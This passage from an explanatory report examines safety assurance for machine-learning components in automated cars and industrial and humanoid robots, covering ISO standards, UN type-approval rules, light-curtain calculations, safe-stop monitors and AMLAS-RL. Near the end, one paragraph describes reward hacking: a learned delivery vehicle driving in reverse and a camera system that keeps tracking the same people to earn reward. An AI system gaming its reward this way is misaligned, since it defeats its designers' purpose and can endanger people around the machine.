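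The system can still steer gently out of the lane, but an attentive driver can easily correct that, so this hazard usually gets no ASIL. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours. By the rule used for the city car's detector, 3,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. Twenty cars driving 10 hours a day would need 15 days.

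In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away from the road. The limiter still prevents violent steering, but nobody corrects the gentle drift. The human drivers in BMW's example cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. If one drift in ten causes such an injury, the car must drift out of its lane no more than about once in 670,000 hours to match them. The same 20 cars would need about 27 years to show this directly.

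The camera and its network now have to be extremely reliable, and no simple program can take over their job. Faults and insufficiencies cause the same drift, so the manufacturer has to keep their combined rate below the limit. Under separate standards, one team could reduce the faults and another the insufficiencies without either being responsible for the combined rate.

### Extending the standards or replacing them

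One argument for extending the existing standards is that suppliers, manufacturers and assessors already know how to use them, having worked with ISO 26262 since 2011, and even a highly automated car contains much ordinary hardware and code. Faults and insufficiencies also need different treatment. Engineers can repair a loose connection or a programming error, but they may have to accept that a detector works poorly in fog and keep the car out of fog instead. ISO 21448 justifies its separate terminology partly for this reason.

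Werling and colleagues accept that the measures differ, but they argue that much of the development work is the same or could be combined. Keeping two sets of documents consistent takes effort, and some responsibilities can end up in neither. They also find the industry's terms misleading. Other industries treat a sensor's inadequate performance as a matter of functional safety, but car engineers class it under "safety of the intended functionality", even though a failure to detect people is not intended. They think a single framework would be leaner and therefore safer.

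However, their own framework is partly an extension of existing standards. It still relies on ISO 26262 for programming errors and builds on ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning. It also comes from one project at one company.

Extending the standards seems sufficient for the city car, since the driver remains responsible and the manufacturer can test the function on the road. The case for a common vehicle-level risk calculation is much stronger at Level 3 and above. The older standards could remain in place, but some document would have to make one team responsible for the calculation and explain how to do it.

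ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving systems, could be the place for it. The reference list of *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives 2025 as the specification's publication year. According to ISO, one of the specification's annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is a provisional document, and ISO's catalogue listed it as "to be revised" in mid-2026. A company that starts developing a new car now may therefore have to justify its safety argument under a later edition.

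### What approval authorities require

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Many countries also require type approval, meaning that an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves. These rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not apply to the city car.

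WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. They must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible, and they must continue to monitor and report performance after release. The cars must record safety-relevant data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

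Manufacturers must also give "structured evidence" that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). This comes close to requiring a safety case, but a safety case must also include an argument. On that wording, a manufacturer could submit well-organised test results without explaining why they support the claim. An authority judging the claim will probably ask for the explanation too.

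The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the rules and approved them unanimously. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, so one country's lenient authority could affect all the others. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted under the 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

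Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to take effect within about a month of the vote, while an official told the news agency AFP that they would do so in January 2027. The discrepancy may be due to the two agreements having different procedures.

The EU supported the UN rules and has also had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Under the EU rules, the authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and audits its safety management system. A manufacturer with a good safety case could reuse much of it for this assessment.

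## Robots: machinery standards and learned control

Type approval covers road vehicles. A robot arm in a warehouse counts as a machine, covered by a separate family of standards. If simple, reliable equipment stops the arm before it can hurt anyone, its builders can let a neural network control the arm without proving much about the network, an option carmakers seldom have.

### An untrusted controller behind a light curtain

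An invented arm sorts parcels. A neural network computes its movements from camera images, and the arm is strong enough to kill someone.

Machine builders assess the risks, then reduce each one in a fixed order. They start with inherently safe design, then add guards and protective devices, and last provide information for users, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety functions that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For the arm, the builder might choose weaker motors, fence off the cell and put a warning on the gate. Workers have to bring in parcels, so one side stays open, with a light curtain (a row of light beams) across it. If someone breaks a beam, a safety controller opens two contactors (heavy-duty switches), cutting power to the arm, which then brakes.

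If the arm can hurt people only inside the cell, the fence and light curtain protect them whatever the network commands, and nobody needs to know how often the network is wrong. The builder has to check that the arm cannot hurt people outside the cell, because a light curtain does not protect them from a parcel thrown over the fence.

The greater the risk, the more reliable the protective equipment has to be. Under ISO 13849-1, three ratings much like those behind an ASIL give a required performance level (PL) from a to e. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) instead, which come from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Both scales limit the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave people unprotected:

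| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 3 |

Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the equipment's redundancy, the lifetime of its parts, the share of failures it detects by itself, and its resistance to failures with a common cause. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop. The button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0, and the two contactors together 1.45. The total of about 7.35 is well within the limit for level e.

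A neural network's mistakes do not fit into this sum, because they do not come from worn or broken parts.

The light curtain also has to be far enough away. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

*S* = *KT* + *C*

where *K* is a person's approach speed (1.6 metres per second for walking), *T* is the time from breaking the beam to standstill, and *C* allows for how far someone can reach through before the curtain detects them. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If the arm stops within 0.3 seconds, the curtain must be about 61 cm from the nearest point the arm can reach.

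### What ISO 10218 adds

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and part 2 for the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working cell. Ding and colleagues list four ways in which ISO 10218 and its companion ISO/TS 15066 let people work close to a robot:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while someone is in the shared area.
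- In hand guiding, a person moves the robot directly.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as someone approaches.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but not hard enough to injure them.

All four restrict what the robot physically does, regardless of how its controller chose the movement. A learned controller can therefore work within them if conventional equipment measures speed, distance and force and enforces the limits.

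This is much harder if a network has to do the measuring, for example by finding people in camera images so that the arm can keep its distance. The network is then part of the safety function, and the integrator faces the same questions about missed people as the city car's team. The four modes define what the robot must do when someone is near, but they do not help the integrator show that the network will find that person.

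The modes also assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power.

### A robot that falls when its power is cut

A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, possibly onto the person it stopped for. It has to stay powered and keep its balance, so its safety depends on the program that keeps it upright. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap", because conventional machines become safe passively, by losing power.

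The study of this gap used a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor encloses most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a command by radio to software on the robot's own computer. That software signals the walking program to bring the robot to a balanced stand.

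Engineers can assess the parts of the design up to the radio command with existing methods, although Ding and colleagues have not yet recalculated the failure rates for this cell. The last link, which was two contactors in the Siemens reference design, is here an ordinary computer and the robot manufacturer's own balancing program. Nobody has established a dangerous failure rate for either, so the whole chain has no performance level, and the study does not claim one.

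Even classifying the stop is difficult. EN 60204-1 distinguishes immediate removal of power (category 0), a controlled stop followed by removal of power (category 1) and a controlled stop with the power left on (category 2). Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1, but the robot needs power to remain standing, which seems closer to category 2. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1.

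The stop can also be too abrupt. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can make it fall. In *ARC-2*, a company draft, Eide and Holt (2026) propose treating the withdrawal of a robot's permission to act separately from physically stopping it. A humanoid could then lose permission to carry cubes but keep permission to take the step it needs for balance. The balancing program would still have no failure rate.

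The time to standstill has these parts:

| Part of the response | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Safety controller's input receives the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 normally, at most 192 |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this appears to include only the normal radio delay. With the full 192 milliseconds, the total is almost 1.3 seconds. A person walking at the standard's speed covers 2 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

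The only stop trials with reported results tested loss of communication. The researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot always reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but with no falls in 12 trials, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%. The researchers leave stopping distances and system reliability to a follow-up study.

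### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a humanoid can't always stop safely, it would help to know in advance when it can. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, train a neural network to estimate this for the G1. For a robot in state *x*, they define

*V*(*x*) = P(the robot reaches a stable stand in time, without a failure on the way)

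A failure can be a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit. The value applies only to one stopping program, since a better one could prevent failure from more states.

To train the monitor, the researchers record the robot as it takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down. They copy the recorded states into a simulator, trigger the stop from each and note whether it succeeds. Most states are easy to classify, so the method samples more densely where the monitor has been making mistakes. In simulation, a monitor trained on 7,339 states sampled this way recognised 87.9% of the unsafe ones. Training on evenly sampled states gave 78.3% with 7,212 states and 89.2% with 12,564.

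In the evenly sampled data, the stop itself failed from about 28% of the states, so an emergency stop at a random moment in this task would fail more than a quarter of the time. Usually the legs stood still while the arms hit something, so the monitor has learned more about collisions at the conveyor than about falls in mid-step. When the researchers increased the floor friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

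On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The "safe" and "unsafe" labels apparently still came from simulated stops, so these figures do not show how often the real robot would have stopped safely.

Sun and colleagues nevertheless say that the monitor can satisfy the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, because one setting recognised 99.38% of unsafe states in simulation. Missing 0.62% would fall within the SIL 2 range for a safety function that a machine needs no more than once a year. However, a humanoid needs this monitor all the time, and for such functions SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, the monitor would miss 6,200 unsafe states per million hours. SIL 2 also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process,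 which classification accuracy cannot provide. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write more cautiously that such a monitor could reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

In addition, the paper defines the monitor's threshold so that raising it should make the monitor stricter, but in the published results lowering it does. An engineer who followed the definition might adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

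Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, also address what the robot should do when a stop is likely to fail. They train a stopping program and two networks. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and the other estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop only if both networks have given a favourable result in each of the last five readings, which span a tenth of a second. Otherwise its joints go into a damped mode and it sinks to the ground.

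The stopping program succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions taken from recorded human movements. The researchers tested the decision rule on another 16,161 simulated stops, of which 797 would have failed. The rule wrongly approved 31 of those 797 and rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. The robot would therefore fall 2,288 times with the rule and 797 without it, although nearly all the falls with the rule would be damped. Whether this is safer depends on how much less a damped fall hurts a bystander, which the study does not measure.

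The researchers also ran 150 trials with a real G1, using five recorded movements of increasing difficulty. The robot failed in 28 of 30 attempts at the hardest. For the second hardest, the paper reports both one failure in 30 and a 50% failure rate. The researchers had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the outputs of the networks under test. This has the same weakness as checking the small drone's distance from the wall with its own faulty position estimate.

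### When a reward replaces the labels

Walking programs like these often come from reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the result is better. Training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. There are no labelled examples, so AMLAS, the six-stage method from York, does not fit directly. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it as AMLAS-RL:

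| Stage | What AMLAS-RL changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | Many requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, and the team marks those that conflict with completing the task |
| 3. Data | The team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting three data sets |
| 4. Learning | The development log also records the reward and the reasons for it |
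| 5. Verification | Testers look for dangerous behaviour that earns a high reward |
| 6. Deployment | The error log records the sequence of events before a failure |

In stage 3, the four data qualities now apply to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real physics (accuracy), cover the conditions of use (completeness) and provide the same kind of sensor readings as the real machine (relevance). The training plan must make the program return to important situations often enough (balance).

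In the validation triangle, the reward is a written version of the purpose, the simulator stands for the context, and the trained program is the realisation. The reward also affects which situations the program explores, so changing the purpose changes the part of the context that the program learns from. Imrie and colleagues note this overlap between stages 3 and 4 and leave it for later work.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It must reach a goal before its energy runs out after 250 time steps, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. The reward increases as the vehicle gets closer to the goal. Each step in an unsafe zone subtracts 0.1 points and a collision subtracts 10.

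These numbers differ from the safety requirements. The penalty for one collision equals the penalty for 100 steps in an unsafe zone, but the requirements do not contain this ratio. According to the hazard analysis, the cargo is at substantial risk after about 20 steps, but the reward penalises the first step as much as the twenty-first. As printed, the formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. This must be a misprint, because the vehicle learned to avoid most collisions, but the same error in working code would encourage them.

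The developers trained the vehicle for 500 runs and tested it. A separate team then verified it from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle. That team also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 more runs and analysed it with a model checker:

| | Requirement | Developers' test (1,000 runs) | Random starts (500 runs) | Starts near the obstacle (250 runs) | Model checker |
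|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collisions | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails two of the three near the obstacle, so the team should go back to stage 3. The targeted test was worth doing because the overall averages did not show these failures.

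The evidence for passing is weaker than it looks. After 304 successes in 500 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 57%. Near the obstacle, 144 successes in 250 runs could easily come from a vehicle that reaches the goal 60% of the time. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the table gives averages. If a quarter of the missions spent 62 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.5, which is under the limit, but a quarter of the cargoes would be at risk.

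The example also assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle's surroundings perfectly, which avoids the problem of context. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

Reward hacking occurs when a program earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous for some cargoes. TR 5469 describes a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people, so it keeps following the same people and misses events elsewhere. Longer training would not correct either behaviour, because both earn a high reward.

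### Rules for learned safety functions

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect safety:

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system during operation. A1 means that it can make decisions automatically, and A2 that it cannot, for instance because it only helps with diagnosis.
- At level B, engineers use it only to develop the system.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.
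- At level D, it is separate and cannot affect the safety function.

The network that moves the parcel arm is at level D if the light curtain and contactors work independently of it. A network that detects people so that the arm can keep its distance is at level A1, and so is a monitor that triggers a humanoid's stop.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. According to the report, existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods. Deep neural networks are more likely to belong to class II or III. The report allows learning during operation only at level D.

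For a class II network at level A1, the report calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which each project has to work out. As a technical report, it contains information and examples but no requirements that an assessor could certify a product against.

Its successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is meant to provide them. ISO/IEC registered the first part, "Requirements", as a project in May 2024. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the second part gives guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. The third part contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft on 11 April 2026.

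The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must take part in assessing safety components with wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

The network in the parcel arm with the light curtain would not require this independent assessment, because it performs no safety function. A network that detects people for the arm might require it. If the developers freeze that network's weights before sale, it is unclear whether the requirement applies, because "self-evolving" suggests a component that continues to learn. A cautious manufacturer would probably ask for the assessment anyway. If the network does continue to learn, TR 5469 offers no accepted way to develop such a safety function.

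The EU's AI Act can also apply. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs independent assessment under machinery law. A self-evolving safety component would therefore fall under both laws. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers have to check the amended text to see which duties apply to machinery and when.

### The factory and the road

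The parcel arm is easier to assure than a car mainly because of where it works:

| | Parcel arm | City car | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the context? | The integrator and the warehouse, who can also change it | The manufacturer, who cannot change the streets | The manufacturer, who can restrict where the car drives |
| Who can stop the machine? | Anyone who breaks a beam or presses the button | The driver | Mostly the car's own software |
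| Who assesses it? | Usually the manufacturer and the integrator | An authority, in countries with type approval | An authority, which under the new UN rules also requires an audited safety management system |

A warehouse can put up a blind if a robot arm's neural network has trouble in low sun, and it can close the open side of the cell if people keep walking in. Carmakers can do neither, so they have to make the learned component much more reliable.

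A humanoid robot in a factory keeps the first advantage but loses much of the second, because anyone can still press the button but the result depends on the robot's own software, as in a driverless car. In a retirement home, it would also lose most of the first advantage, because it could not be fenced off from the residents.

For now, a factory can assume that a walking robot will eventually fall. Ding and colleagues recommend physical protection against falls and a walking speed at which the robot can recover its balance. In practice, this means leaving enough space around the robot that it cannot land on anyone, plus the distance a person covers while the robot stops. A small cell may not have room for both.
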